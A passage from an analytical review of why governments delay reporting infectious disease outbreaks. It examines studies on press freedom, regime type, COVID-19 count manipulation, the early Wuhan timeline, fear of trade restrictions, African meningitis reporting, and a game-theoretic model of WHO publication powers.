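Repeated outbreaks in one country cause a similar problem. The model treats all 318 outbreaks as independent, but a country's press freedom usually changes slowly, so its tenth outbreak adds little information about press freedom beyond the first nine. If a country with a controlled press also has poor roads and few laboratories, and appears in the data fifteen times, the model counts its fifteen slow reports as fifteen separate pieces of evidence that a controlled press slows reporting. Giving each country its own baseline would solve this, because the estimate would then depend on whether reporting in a country sped up when its press became freer.

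The model also has no term for calendar year. Delays shortened between 1996 and 2009 while internet use rose almost everywhere, so the estimate for internet use may also reflect other improvements over those years. This is less of a concern for press freedom, which did not rise comparably worldwide.

McAlarnen and colleagues also present changes within countries, but these are predictions from their model. China's expected delay falls from 13.3 days in 2003 to 5.7 in 2009. They suggest scrutiny after SARS and the new International Health Regulations as possible reasons, but the model includes neither. Its predictions for a country change only when that country's press score, internet use, health spending or phone coverage changes. The expected delay for the Democratic Republic of the Congo rises from 12.0 days in 2007 to 17.6 in 2008, which they link to a change of government, but the predicted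 rise does not show that any Congolese outbreak took longer to become public.

### Longer gaps in freer countries

Tsai and colleagues appear to have found that the gap between a ProMED post and the WHO's report on the same event was longer in freer countries. Of their 322 pairs of reports, 272 concerned avian influenza and 50 concerned H1N1 influenza.

The study measured openness with Freedom House's civil liberties score, which covers freedom of expression but also the rule of law, the right to organise and personal autonomy. It averaged each country's score over 2003 to 2007 and classed the country as free, partly free or not free. A gap of more than three days counted as long, and 116 of the 322 pairs had one. The regression controlled for the year, human development and the number of doctors and nurses.

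| Civil liberties | Odds ratio for a long gap | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Not free | 1 (reference) | |
| Partly free | 5.77 | 1.07 to 31.19 |
| Free | 10.57 | 1.71 to 65.20 |

An odds ratio of 10.57 can correspond to a much smaller ratio between the shares of reports with a long gap. If 10 percent of reports from countries that are not free had a long gap, the odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 10.57 gives a share of 54 percent, about five times as large. The ends of the interval correspond to 16 and 88 percent, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Many of the reports also describe the spread of a single epidemic within one country, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

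In the regression, the odds of a long gap rise by 40 percent a year, although Tsai and colleagues report that the gap shrank over time. This mismatch may arise because a few very long gaps in 2003 pulled up the early average, or because one of the variables is coded in reverse. The direction of the civil liberties result is still probably right, because the simple averages also show the longest gaps in free countries.

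This result is compatible with faster reporting in countries with a free press, because the gap is measured from the ProMED post, not from the outbreak. In two hypothetical countries, a hospital recognises an outbreak on day 4. In the first, newspapers report it the next day, ProMED posts the story at once, and the WHO reports it a week later. In the second, the authorities keep the outbreak out of the press for almost four weeks.

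| | Free press | Controlled press |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital recognises the outbreak | day 4 | day 4 |
| Press report and ProMED post | day 5 | day 29 |
| WHO report | day 12 | day 30 |
| Detection-to-publication interval | 1 day | 25 days |
| Gap between ProMED and the WHO | 7 days | 1 day |

The public in the first country learns of the outbreak 24 days sooner than in the second, and the WHO reports it 18 days sooner. The gap between the public learning of the outbreak and the WHO reporting it is therefore six days longer in the first country. Tsai and colleagues expected this because they took the gap as a sign of how easily news reaches the outside world without official approval.

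They also give a less flattering explanation, that official reporting in developed democracies may be slow because many offices have to agree. If the press reports an outbreak on day 5 and the government tells the WHO on day 12, the gap alone doesn't show whether the press was early or the government late. Measuring the time from onset to each report separately could show which. This is possible at least for events with an onset date, since Tsai and colleagues used the onset dates in the WHO's reports to match the pairs.

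Their selection of reports may also understate the difference between countries. They matched 423 pairs, then excluded 101 in which ProMED got its information from the WHO. ProMED had evidently found nothing earlier in those cases, as one would expect where journalists can't write about outbreaks. If most of the 101 came from countries with few civil liberties, including them would add many short or negative gaps to that group.

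### Who speaks first

If a free press speeds up publication by breaking the news itself, outbreaks that journalists and other outsiders announce first should become public sooner than those that governments announce first. Mondor and colleagues found that nongovernmental sources, including aid organisations and individual witnesses, were the first to announce 39 percent of outbreaks. The median time from onset to publication was 23 days for these outbreaks and 33 days for those that a government announced first.

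| WHO region | Share announced first by a nongovernmental source | Median days, nongovernmental | Median days, governmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 41 of 126 (33%) | 31 | 37 |
| Americas | 12 of 25 (48%) | 25 | 30 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 9 of 33 (27%) | 31 | 41 |
| Europe | 9 of 20 (45%) | 20 | 31 |
| South-East Asia | 11 of 19 (58%) | 14 | 28 |
| Western Pacific | 21 of 43 (49%) | 18 | 26 |
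| All | 103 of 266 (39%) | 23 | 33 |

The ten-day difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.200), and neither is the difference in any single region. Mondor and colleagues think they had too few outbreaks to confirm a real effect. The median delay was shorter in all six regions when a nongovernmental source came first, but after adjusting for region and period, delays were only 5 percent shorter, with an interval from 23 percent shorter to 18 percent longer. The regression compares means, so a few very long delays in the nongovernmental group could offset its lower median.

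Even a clear difference between governmental and nongovernmental sources would be hard to interpret, because each outbreak counts under whichever source reported it first. If a government announces an outbreak on day 10, it counts as governmental, even if a newspaper would have reported it on day 12. That leaves journalists with outbreaks that the government had not yet noticed or did not want to announce, some of which may have started long before they were reported. If officials announce an outbreak early because they expect the press to find out, the press deserves some of the credit, but the outbreak still counts as governmental.

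Governmental sources became significantly faster at reporting outbreaks over the period. If competition from the press was one reason, they should have sped up most in countries with a free press. This could be checked with existing outbreak dates and Freedom House's scores, but Mondor and colleagues did not include press freedom in their analysis.

The Eastern Mediterranean, where many countries have a controlled press, had the smallest share of outbreaks first reported by nongovernmental sources. This fits the idea that informal news depends on freedom to publish, but the evidence is weak because the region had only 33 outbreaks and Mondor and colleagues had difficulty telling from ProMED posts who had reported first. They also cite an earlier estimate that informal sources first identify 65 percent of the outbreaks the WHO recognises, well above their own 39 percent. The two figures measure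 different things, because a source can alert the WHO without telling the public.

Davies (2017) argues in *Infectious Disease Outbreak Response* that the WHO has struggled in practice to protect its right to use reports from non-government sources. This treaty right is of little use if doctors and journalists are afraid to speak.

### Later evidence from COVID-19

Nobody appears to have tested again since 2014 whether press freedom affects delays in outbreak reporting. According to *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, the plan for a study of field epidemiologists, earlier research on what determines outbreak reporting has mostly examined countries' ability to detect and report. Zinnbauer (2024), in *Why media freedom matters*, reviewed the evidence for the Media Freedom Coalition, a group of over 50 states that campaigns for a free press.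 He reports that countries with free media counted COVID-19 deaths more truthfully and that their governments and citizens responded more strongly when deaths rose. He cites no measurement of how quickly countries report outbreaks, although evidence that free media speed up reporting would have helped his case.

Research on press freedom and COVID-19 is mostly about whether governments published honest numbers. Roukema (2020), in *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts*, looked for daily case counts that were suspiciously smooth. If infections were independent, the daily count in a country with about 400 new cases a day would typically vary by about 20, the square root of 400. Real infections come in clusters, which increases the variation, and clusters of four would double it to about 40. Variation much below 20 is hard to explain by a natural process.

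Roukema estimated the cluster size that best fitted each country's daily case counts. A value below 1 makes no sense as a cluster size and indicates that the counts are too smooth. In its smoothest 28 days, Algeria had a value below 0.1, which means that counts of around 400 cases a day would vary by only about 6. Tajikistan, Turkey, Russia, Belarus, Albania, the United Arab Emirates and Nicaragua had values below 0.5. Countries with smoother counts tended to have less press freedom, as scored by Reporters Without Borders, and the correlation was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. It is a simple correlation, so national wealth or the quality of the health administration could explain some of it.

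Counts could be smooth without anyone inventing the numbers. Roukema suggests that an office might approve a fixed number of test results each day, however many are waiting. That would also delay reporting, because some results would wait on busy days. His method can't distinguish such a queue from invented numbers, and it doesn't measure how long the results waited.

*The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* found that freer media were associated with fewer recorded COVID-19 cases but more recorded deaths. It attributes the fewer cases to better public information and the additional deaths to more honest counting. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but honest counting should also raise the number of recorded cases. Using one explanation for cases and the other for deaths allows almost any result to count in favour of a free press, so the finding is weaker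 evidence for press freedom than it appears.

Besley and Dray, in *The Political Economy of Lockdown*, dealt with inaccurate counts more carefully. They studied how free media affected the response of governments and the public to rising deaths, and used deaths simulated by an epidemic model to correct for errors in the official figures. Reporting delays have no equivalent correction, because a model can estimate deaths in a known epidemic but not the date on which an official first heard of an outbreak and decided to say nothing.

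## Democracy and reporting speed

Several features of democracy besides a free press might make a government quicker to admit to an outbreak. Voters can remove a government that handled a disease badly, opposition parties can question ministers, and courts can protect an official who reported bad news. The evidence that democracies report sooner is thin. Kluberg and colleagues appear to have the only worldwide figures on delays by type of regime, and the slowest countries in them are neither the most nor the least democratic. Research on COVID-19 shows more clearly that democracies published more honest death counts, but that does not mean they reported outbreaks sooner.

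### Reasons to expect a difference

McMann and Tisch (2021), in *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths*, give reasons to expect elected leaders to take epidemics more seriously than dictators do. Elected leaders need the support of a large part of the population, so they have a reason to provide things that benefit everyone, such as protection from disease. A dictator can stay in power with the support of the army or a few rich families, and can reward them directly. Legislators and judges can also force a reluctant elected leader to act.

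The argument applies to reporting, because an early warning benefits everyone too. A leader who hides an outbreak also runs a greater risk where opposition parties and newspapers are independent, because they could find out and make the leader answer for both the outbreak and hiding it. A provincial official who expects fair treatment has less reason to keep bad news from the capital. This protection is probably far from complete, since fear of blame was common among the field epidemiologists whom Talwar and colleagues surveyed across 19 countries and territories.

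The main counter-argument is that a centralised state can order every clinic to report and punish those that don't. After SARS, China built an advanced reporting network meant to connect doctors with the central government. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, list related advantages that autocracies have in fighting an epidemic, including fewer institutions that can block a decision and leaders who can impose unpopular measures without fearing the next election. These advantages matter more for lockdowns than for reporting, because a health ministry rarely needs a new law to announce an outbreak.

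Elected leaders also have reasons to hide outbreaks. Bad news can cost them votes, and leaders fear losing trade under any type of regime. An autocrat who controls the press may even have less need for secrecy, because he can admit the outbreak and blame it on nature or foreigners.

Knutsen and Kolvani distinguish the will to report an outbreak from the ability to do so, and argue that democracy mainly provides the will, while a competent administration provides the ability. If they are right, regime type should matter most after an outbreak has been detected, and should matter little in a country that cannot detect outbreaks.

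### Delays by Polity score

Kluberg and colleagues sorted outbreaks by the country's Polity score in the year of the outbreak. The score runs from −10 for a hereditary monarchy to 10 for a full democracy. The last column below shows the difference between the two medians.

| Polity score | Outbreaks with a detection date | Median days to detection (95% interval) | Median days to public communication (95% interval) | Difference |
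|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 67 | 17 (10 to 23.3) | 23 (17 to 30) | 6 |
| 1 to 7 | 84 | 23.5 (15 to 32) | 32 (26 to 48) | 8.5 |
| −2 to 0 | 67 | 35 (22.3 to 51) | 47 (33 to 64) | 12 |
| −10 to −3 | 87 | 10 (4 to 22) | 32.5 (22.3 to 44.5) | 22.5 |

Both median delays rise through the first three groups in the table, but the least democratic countries detected outbreaks soonest and published them about as quickly as the second group. If democracy simply made reporting faster, these countries would have the longest delays. The publication intervals for the most and least democratic groups overlap, so the 9.5-day difference between them could be chance. The difference between the most democratic group and the countries that score −2 to 0 is clearer, because their publication intervals do not overlap.

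That third group's slow reporting may have little to do with democracy. A country whose central government has collapsed gets a 0 in the version of the Polity score that researchers usually use. If Kluberg and colleagues used this version, the group includes countries in civil war with hardly any working health service.

In the least democratic group, the difference between the medians is 69 percent of the median time to publication, compared with about a quarter in each of the other three groups. One would expect this pattern if authoritarian governments found outbreaks quickly and then withheld the news. In that case, the argument about central control and the argument about concealment would both be partly right.

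The difference between the median time to detection and the median time to publication is an especially poor guide to the typical delay between detection and publication when a group mixes very fast and very slow outbreaks. For example, almost half of the outbreaks might be influenza clusters that become public within days, and almost half might be cholera outbreaks that take a month to detect and a few more days to publish. Both medians would then depend on the few outbreaks in between, and they could be three weeks apart even if officials published nearly every outbreak within days of detecting it.

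The least democratic group may well be such a mixture. The Polity project rates both China and Vietnam at −7, and both had many human cases of H5 influenza. The rule that counts a hospital stay as detection makes such outbreaks look quickly detected. The Western Pacific also combines early detection with much later publication. However, the region cannot explain the whole pattern, because only 47 outbreaks with a detection date came from there, so at least 40 of the 87 in the least democratic group came from elsewhere. Kluberg and colleagues do not break down the Polity groups by region or disease, so the influence of influenza is a conjecture.

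The comparison also does not adjust for wealth, region, disease or year, and it excludes the 11 percent of outbreaks without a Polity score. On the other hand, it probably misses some withholding, because intervals without a separate detection date were set to zero.

Changes over time are inconclusive. In the least democratic group, the daily chance of detection rose by 8 percent a year (95 percent interval 4 to 13) and that of publication by 3 percent (0 to 7). Over 18 years, these increases multiply the daily chances by about 4 and 1.7. In the most democratic group, the yearly increases were 4 percent for detection and 1 percent for publication. Detection in authoritarian countries therefore seems to have improved much more than publication, which could happen if governments invested in surveillance but did not become more open. The spread of H5 influenza after 2003 could also produce this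 result through the hospital rule. Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend across the Polity groups, and the intervals for the four groups overlap.

Anyone with the original dataset could fairly easily test the argument that governments withhold reports of outbreaks. They would calculate the time from detection to publication for each outbreak, leave out influenza, and compare regimes within the same region.

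### False counts and late news

A reporting delay ends with the first public statement, whether or not it is true. A government that announces 30 cases on day 10 has a delay of 10 days, even if it knows of 300. Another government might say nothing for three months and then publish every case. Both may be trying to hide bad news, so false counts are some evidence of how willing a government is to disclose outbreaks, but they don't show how many days it takes to do so.

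Knutsen and Kolvani estimated how many COVID-19 deaths governments left out of their official counts by subtracting official COVID-19 deaths up to September 2021 from *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. They measured democracy in 2019, before the pandemic, with a 0-to-1 index from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) that covers free elections, free expression and freedom of association. V-Dem relies heavily on ratings by country experts.

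| Score on the democracy index | Countries | Official deaths per 100,000 | Unreported deaths per 100,000 | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 91 | 116 | 51 | 69% |
| Below 0.5 | 81 | 39 | 152 | 20% |

Officially reported COVID-19 deaths per head were three times as high in democracies as in autocracies. With unreported deaths included, the average rates are 167 in democracies and 191 in autocracies.

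Autocracies also tend to have weaker administrations, which may miss deaths unintentionally. Knutsen and Kolvani therefore controlled for how impartial and rule-following a country's officials are, along with income, population, age structure and life expectancy. A move from the bottom to the top of the democracy index was still associated with about 150 fewer unreported deaths per 100,000 people. No country makes such a move, and a more realistic difference, from 0.3 to 0.7, corresponds to about 60 fewer. The full-range estimate falls to 129 and becomes less certain when they also control for doctors, hospital beds and respiratory disease.

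As predicted, the association with democracy depended on the quality of the administration. Free elections do little to improve the death count if nobody registers deaths in the countryside. The association was statistically significant only where the administration scored above about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results are less secure because the measure of unreported deaths is partly circular. Where a country publishes no mortality data, *The Economist* estimates excess deaths with a model that uses 121 indicators, including some of V-Dem's own ratings of democracy and free expression. For an autocracy without these data, the estimate therefore depends partly on its being an autocracy. Knutsen and Kolvani acknowledge the problem but do not know whether it exaggerates or hides the difference between regimes.

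Wigley (2024), in *Regime type and data manipulation*, relied less on excess deaths by using three signs of manipulation for nearly all sovereign states. The first was the ratio of excess deaths to reported deaths. The second was whether the daily numbers departed from Benford's law, under which about 30 percent of the numbers in many natural data sets begin with a 1. The third was whether the daily counts were too smooth, which Roukema had also looked for. Wigley controlled for causes of honest undercounting, such as a weak health system. More democratic countries showed less sign of manipulation on all three measures. Opposition parties without autonomy and the absence of free and fair elections best predicted deliberate undercounting.

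*On the Manipulation of Information by Governments* covers 134 countries in 2020–21 and estimates that between 45 and 55 percent of governments misreported COVID-19 deaths. Misreporting was more common where governments faced few constraints, which fits the argument that governments are more honest when someone can expose them. But it was also more common in countries that held elections, so elections alone do not appear to ensure honest reporting. The two findings are compatible if misreporting is most common where the government worries about an election and the opposition is too weak to check its numbers.

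None of these studies measured how quickly governments disclosed information. They used total or daily counts from COVID-19, a pandemic whose existence no government could hide for long, although it could hide how badly its own country had been hit. The first report of a new outbreak is a different decision because the rest of the world may not yet be looking. Even a government that would never falsify its counts might delay that report by two weeks.

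McMann and Tisch claim that speed explains why democracies fare better in epidemics, but this claim has little direct support. In their data for 1900–2019, the most democratic regimes had about 70 percent fewer epidemic deaths than the most authoritarian, other things being equal. Concealment is unlikely to have created this result, since concealed deaths would make autocracies look better than they were. However, the study measured deaths, not response times. Their separate work on COVID-19 found that nearly all countries responded quickly, whatever their institutions. The exceptions were seven countries that had outbreaks in the first months.

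### The first weeks in Wuhan

COVID-19 is the best-documented case of an authoritarian government accused of withholding information about an outbreak. By the usual measure, China was not especially slow to report it. The US Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China*, updated in May 2020, gives 17 November, 1 December and 8 December 2019 as possible dates when the first patient's symptoms began. On 27 December, a Wuhan doctor named Zhang Jixian reported three members of one family with unexplained pneumonia. The city's health commission made its first public statement on 31 December.

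The communication delay for COVID-19 was 23 days if counted from 8 December, the date the Chinese authorities gave, and 44 days if counted from 17 November. The first figure equals the median for the most democratic countries in Kluberg's data, and both are far below the 87 days China took to report SARS. China was no more democratic in 2019 than in 2003, so something other than the type of regime must explain the improvement.

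The serious delays came after the first announcement. For each piece of information, the table compares the date someone in China reportedly knew or suspected it with the date it became public.

| Information | Known or suspected | Public | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster of unexplained pneumonia | 27 December | 31 December | 4 |
| A new coronavirus as the cause | 27 December | 9 January | 13 |
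| The virus's genetic sequence | 29 December | 11 January | 13 |
| Spread from person to person | 27 December | 20 January | 24 |

Some of these delays have innocent explanations. The early date for the coronavirus is the day a genetics company phoned one hospital, and another laboratory result from the same week wrongly identified the virus as SARS. BGI Genomics, the first company known to have sequenced the virus, did not realise at the time that the virus had caused several illnesses, according to a source there. The early date for person-to-person spread is the date of Zhang's own inference from the family cluster. But medical workers had also begun to fall ill in December, and the authorities did not acknowledge any such infections until 20 January.

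Even the quick first announcement owed much to leaks. On 30 December, the Wuhan health commission sent two urgent notices meant only for hospitals, and someone posted each one online within minutes. The next morning, a journalist at Yicai, a state-owned business news outlet, confirmed the notices by calling the commission's public hotline, and Yicai published a story at 10:16. The commission issued its own statement at 13:38. Chinese journalists and internet users evidently had enough freedom to force the news out on the first day, but not enough to keep reporting it.

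The WHO, too, learned of the outbreak without a formal notification. Its headquarters saw a translation of the Yicai story on ProMED. In a revised account, reported by AFP in Dawn, the WHO added that its China office had found the commission's statement online the same day. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020), in a partisan report critical of China, notes that the Chinese government temporarily withdrew its claim to have notified the WHO on 31 December. The WHO formally asked for verification on 1 January. The treaty allows 24 hours for a reply, but China's own timeline dates its regular briefings to the WHO from 3 January.

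Local and provincial officials are responsible for much of the documented suppression. Wuhan police announced on 1 January that they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors". A hospital official rebuked Ai Fen, an emergency doctor who had shared a laboratory report, and police made her colleague Li Wenliang sign a reprimand. The provincial health commission reportedly ordered genetics companies to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those they had. The city issued no updates during a political meeting there from 6 to 10 January. On 11 January, it lowered its case total from 59 to 41, where it stayed until 16 January, during a second political meeting. This timing is the best evidence of a political motive, because a shortage of tests would not follow the meeting schedule.

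Beijing knew about the outbreak by 31 December, when Wuhan informed the national health authorities and they sent experts. National broadcasters repeated a police warning about rumours. According to one account from its staff, the national disease control centre had sequenced the virus by 3 January, eight days before China shared the sequence. According to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*, Wang Guangfa, one of the experts from Beijing, declared on 11 January that the spread was under control. *People's Daily*, the party newspaper that officials watch for signs of the leadership's priorities, did not mention the epidemic until 21 January.

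Local officials may still have misled the experts from Beijing. The Congressional Research Service considered it unclear who had decided to withhold information. Wuhan's mayor said on national television that the law prevented the city from releasing it without permission from higher authorities. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, central control slowed disclosure even as it helped the capital learn of the outbreak, and the distinction between local and national withholding may be partly artificial.

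In their chronology for the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, Singh, McNab and colleagues also found that alerts could have been faster at local, national and international levels. They drew on literature reviews, WHO documents and submissions to the panel. The panel's interim report, quoted in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*, criticises local and national health authorities in China for not applying control measures more forcefully. This criticism concerns their response rather than their reporting, since the measures could have been too weak even if the authorities had disclosed everything.

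The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada argues that the information available on 31 December was already enough for other governments to prepare. This is a fair point about governments with expert staff, such as Taiwan's, whose disease control centre wrote to the WHO that same day to ask about the cases. The argument applies much less to the residents of Wuhan, who saw a case count that had stopped rising. A community of 40,000 households held its annual banquet on 18 January, and about five million people left the city before travel restrictions began on 23 January.

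### A late correction in Peru

Democracies also report outbreaks late. In Kluberg's most democratic group, half of the outbreaks took at least 23 days to become public. Peru is a well-documented example, though the delay there was in reporting the size of a known epidemic, not its discovery.

For more than a year, Peru counted a death as COVID-19 only if the patient had tested positive, and it had too few tests for everyone with symptoms. The government then widened the definition to include people who had symptoms or had been in contact with a patient. The official total rose from 69,342 to 180,764, close to the estimates from excess mortality. Knutsen and Kolvani date the change to June 2020, but they evidently meant 2021, because the totals are far too high for the first few months of the pandemic.

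In this account, Peru's undercount was involuntary, and nothing in it suggests that officials hid deaths they knew about. The public still went without an accurate count for over a year, much longer than the people of Wuhan waited to hear that the virus spread between people. A country can therefore be open about its figures and still inform its citizens very late if it lacks the means to collect accurate ones.

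Russia is a better comparison with Peru than China is, because Russia and Peru had both published counts that were far too low. By November 2020, Russia's own mortality data implied three times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. Its statistics agency attributed more than 81 percent of the excess deaths to the disease, but the government did not change the official count. Peru's government replaced its count with one that made its record look far worse. A comparison of two countries cannot establish a general difference between regimes, but it suggests researchers should also measure how long governments take to correct a false or incomplete first report.

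## Fear of trade and travel restrictions

When a government announces an outbreak, other countries may turn away its citizens and refuse its exports. Slow reporting could therefore mean that a state did not know about its outbreak, or that it knew and preferred to say nothing. There is reasonable evidence that unwillingness to report adds to delays, and African countries seem to have reported meningitis more often once a report could bring them vaccine. Since 2007 the WHO has had the power to publish without a state's consent, but it is less certain that this has reduced concealment.

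### What other countries do after a report

The WHO can advise states against closing their borders, but it cannot stop them. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, it recommended against trade and travel restrictions because it thought they would not prevent the disease from spreading. Forty-seven states imposed them anyway (Worsnop 2016, *Domestic politics and the WHO’s International Health Regulations*). *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2017) puts the share at close to 25 percent of states for both H1N1 and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (Lencucha and Bandara 2021) cites a figure of over 30 percent for Ebola, probably because that count used a different definition of a breach. These were two of the most alarming outbreaks of the period, so the figures probably overstate how many states impose restrictions after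 an ordinary report of cholera or yellow fever.

Worsnop argues that leaders use restrictions as political cover, because a border closure shows voters that the government is doing something, whether or not the closure works. *Provoking Barriers* argues that the WHO can make this worse by declaring an international emergency, because the declaration raises alarm and states face few consequences for ignoring the advice that comes with it. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, make a similar argument about border restrictions during COVID-19.

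The threat of restrictions would remain even if every government followed WHO advice, because private companies also make these decisions. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks*, which combined a literature review with case studies and interviews, found that the travel industry's own decisions contributed significantly to the interruption of travel during the West African Ebola epidemic, alongside those of states.

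The losses can be large. Lencucha and Bandara report that hotels in China lost 80 percent of their guests during SARS, and that Mexico's pork exports to Japan fell by more than 60 percent after the 2009 influenza outbreak. Kenya, though far from the Ebola epidemic, lost visitors who feared the disease, so a country's neighbours may also have a reason to want it to conceal an outbreak. But such figures exaggerate the incentive to conceal. Many of China's hotel guests stayed away because of a real epidemic, and hiding it for three months did not prevent the losses. The incentive depends on the difference between what a government loses by reporting now and what it can expect to lose if the news comes out later, and nobody has measured that difference.

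### Unable or unwilling

In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) tested both explanations using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. Worsnop found evidence that states' unwillingness to report, and not just their inability, leads to delays, and concludes that better surveillance is critical but may not be enough. Policy also has to reduce the economic and political harm that states face for reporting, Worsnop argues.

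Unwillingness to report an outbreak is hard to study because governments do not record a decision to keep quiet. Researchers have to infer it from circumstances that would give a government a reason to hide an outbreak, and those circumstances may also affect delays in other ways.

The two explanations also overlap, because a government partly chooses how much it knows about outbreaks. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) modelled this choice with game theory in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*. One Health Trust (2011), a research organisation, notes in a summary of the work that a country that does no surveillance cannot report an outbreak. A government that expects to be harmed by reporting an outbreak has less reason to pay for the laboratory that would detect it, and its failure to detect outbreaks then looks like a lack of capacity.

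Laxminarayan and Malani also consider "preemptive sanctions", restrictions that other countries impose because they fear an outbreak that no one has yet confirmed. Not knowing about an outbreak protects a country's exports if its trading partners wait for confirmation, but keeping quiet protects them much less if those partners act on rumours. In that case, a credible report might even reassure them.

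Delays can also be mistaken for concealment. Detection was slow in Thai hotels mostly because doctors rarely test first for the disease involved, although the delay might look like an attempt to protect tourism.

### Meningitis reports from Africa

An outbreak that a government hides permanently has no reporting delay to measure, but it does lower the number of reports. Counts can therefore reveal concealment that delays miss. The difficulty is that a count also depends on how many outbreaks there are and how many of them anyone notices:

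P(report) = P(outbreak) × P(detection, given an outbreak) × P(report, given detection)

Fear of restrictions should mainly lower the last of these probabilities. A researcher has to show that the other two did not fall before attributing a fall in reports to fear.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines two changes in African countries' incentives to report meningococcal meningitis. The first followed an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated from 1988 and reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was endemic. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many pilgrims, so a country that reported meningitis risked making it harder for its citizens to enter Saudi Arabia. The second change came after another large epidemic in 1996, when the WHO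 set up a group that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries whose weekly cases had crossed an epidemic threshold. Reporting could then help a country get vaccine.

The researchers used yearly meningitis counts from 54 countries for 1966–2002. They recorded whether each country reported any cases each year and calculated the change from the year before. Their regression compares the average yearly change under each policy with the change in the 1980s before the Hajj rule, when reporting was nearly flat. Measles was a control because neither policy gave countries a new reason to report or hide it.

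| Period | Effect of a report | Meningitis | Measles | Meningitis relative to measles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1995 | Possible trouble for pilgrims | −5.0 | −1.6 | −3.4 (−7.5 to 0.7) |
| 1997–2002 | Access to vaccine | +6.2 | −0.4 | +6.6 (2.7 to 10.5) |

The figures are percentage points of countries per year, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. A fall of 5 points a year for seven years means about 19 of the 54 countries stopped reporting meningitis. The later rise of 6.2 points a year for six years would mean about 20 resumed.

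The evidence that help encourages reporting is clearly stronger than the evidence that penalties discourage it. Measured against measles, the rise after 1996 is almost certainly not due to chance, but the fall after 1988 could be. Comparing countries by religion adds little. Laxminarayan and colleagues report a larger fall in Muslim countries than in others (5.4 against 2.4 points a year), as one would expect if the Hajj rule caused it. But they counted any country with a Muslim population above 1 percent as Muslim, which left only six countries in the other group. The standard error for those six was 5.9 points, too large for the comparison to detect a difference of this size.

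The Hajj rule might also have reduced meningitis itself, since it led more people to be vaccinated. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that cases should then have fallen everywhere, but the countries that stopped reporting were mostly those that had never had many cases. Reporting fell much less in the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with frequent epidemics. The researchers think a country with a few dozen cases could credibly claim to have none, but a country known for large epidemics could not.

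This reply is weaker than it looks, because the study recorded only whether a country reported any cases. If vaccination had halved the disease everywhere, a country that fell from 1,400 cases to 700 would still count as reporting, while one that fell from two cases to none would not. Real improvement would therefore produce the same pattern as concealment. Saudi Arabia did not enforce the rule strictly and many pilgrims arrived unvaccinated, which is a better reason to doubt that vaccination explains the fall. But weak enforcement should also have made the rule less frightening.

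The rise after 1996 is harder to explain without incentives. More vaccine should have meant fewer outbreaks and so fewer reports. The WHO introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis at the same time, which improved detection and record-keeping. The new method should have helped most inside the meningitis belt, but reporting rose more outside it. That is some evidence for incentives, although reporting had also fallen further outside the belt and had more room to recover. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that their study cannot prove causality. The study also doesn't measure delays in days, so a country that began reporting meningitis in 1997 may still have reported it late.

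Unfair terms can also make a government less cooperative. Lencucha and Bandara describe how Indonesia shared samples of H5N1 influenza with WHO-affiliated laboratories, then learned that drug companies were patenting modified strains of the virus. It stopped sharing samples, partly to ensure that Indonesians would benefit from any vaccine. In 2011 the WHO introduced a framework that promised fairer distribution of vaccines and other benefits.

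### Publishing without the state's consent

Before 2007, a state could keep an outbreak out of Disease Outbreak News by refusing to confirm it. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) describes how this worked during SARS. The WHO asked China for information after the first alert in November 2002, but the government dismissed the request. After reports in the Hong Kong media, the WHO made a second formal request on 10 February 2003. The government confirmed the outbreak only after this request, and insisted everything was under control.

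Article 10 of the revised International Health Regulations weakened this veto. If a state does not cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other states "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk". Governments worried about the economic consequences, so the negotiators added consultation procedures as a compromise. One weakness of this power is that, according to Lencucha and Bandara, the WHO generally has to tell a government where an unofficial report came from, so the doctor or organisation that sent it could be punished.

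Ge uses a formal model to ask which states this power should affect. It has three actors: the state with the outbreak, the WHO, and powerful countries such as the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The affected state and the WHO both know how severe the outbreak is. The state decides whether to report it, and the WHO then decides whether to publish. The powerful countries see what the other two have done and choose how much help to send (m) and how strict a ban to impose (b), each between 0 and 1. For a severe outbreak, leaving out small fixed costs, the payoffs are:

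- Affected state: −(1 − m) − b − ε
- WHO: −(1 − m − b) − p
- Powerful countries: −(1 − m − b) − α(1 − m + b) − γm²/2 − λb²/2

The affected state suffers from the ban and from whatever harm from the disease the help doesn't prevent. It also loses a little reputation, ε, if it conceals an outbreak that the WHO publishes. The WHO wants the disease contained, which both help and bans promote, but it suffers political damage, p, if it overrides the state. Ge represents the treaty reform as a fall in p from 1 to 0.

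The powerful countries want to keep the disease out. They also share some of the affected state's losses because of their political and economic ties with it. The strength of these ties, α, runs from 0 (complete isolation) to 1 (full integration). The last two terms are the costs of help and of bans, and Ge assumes that help costs more (γ > λ).

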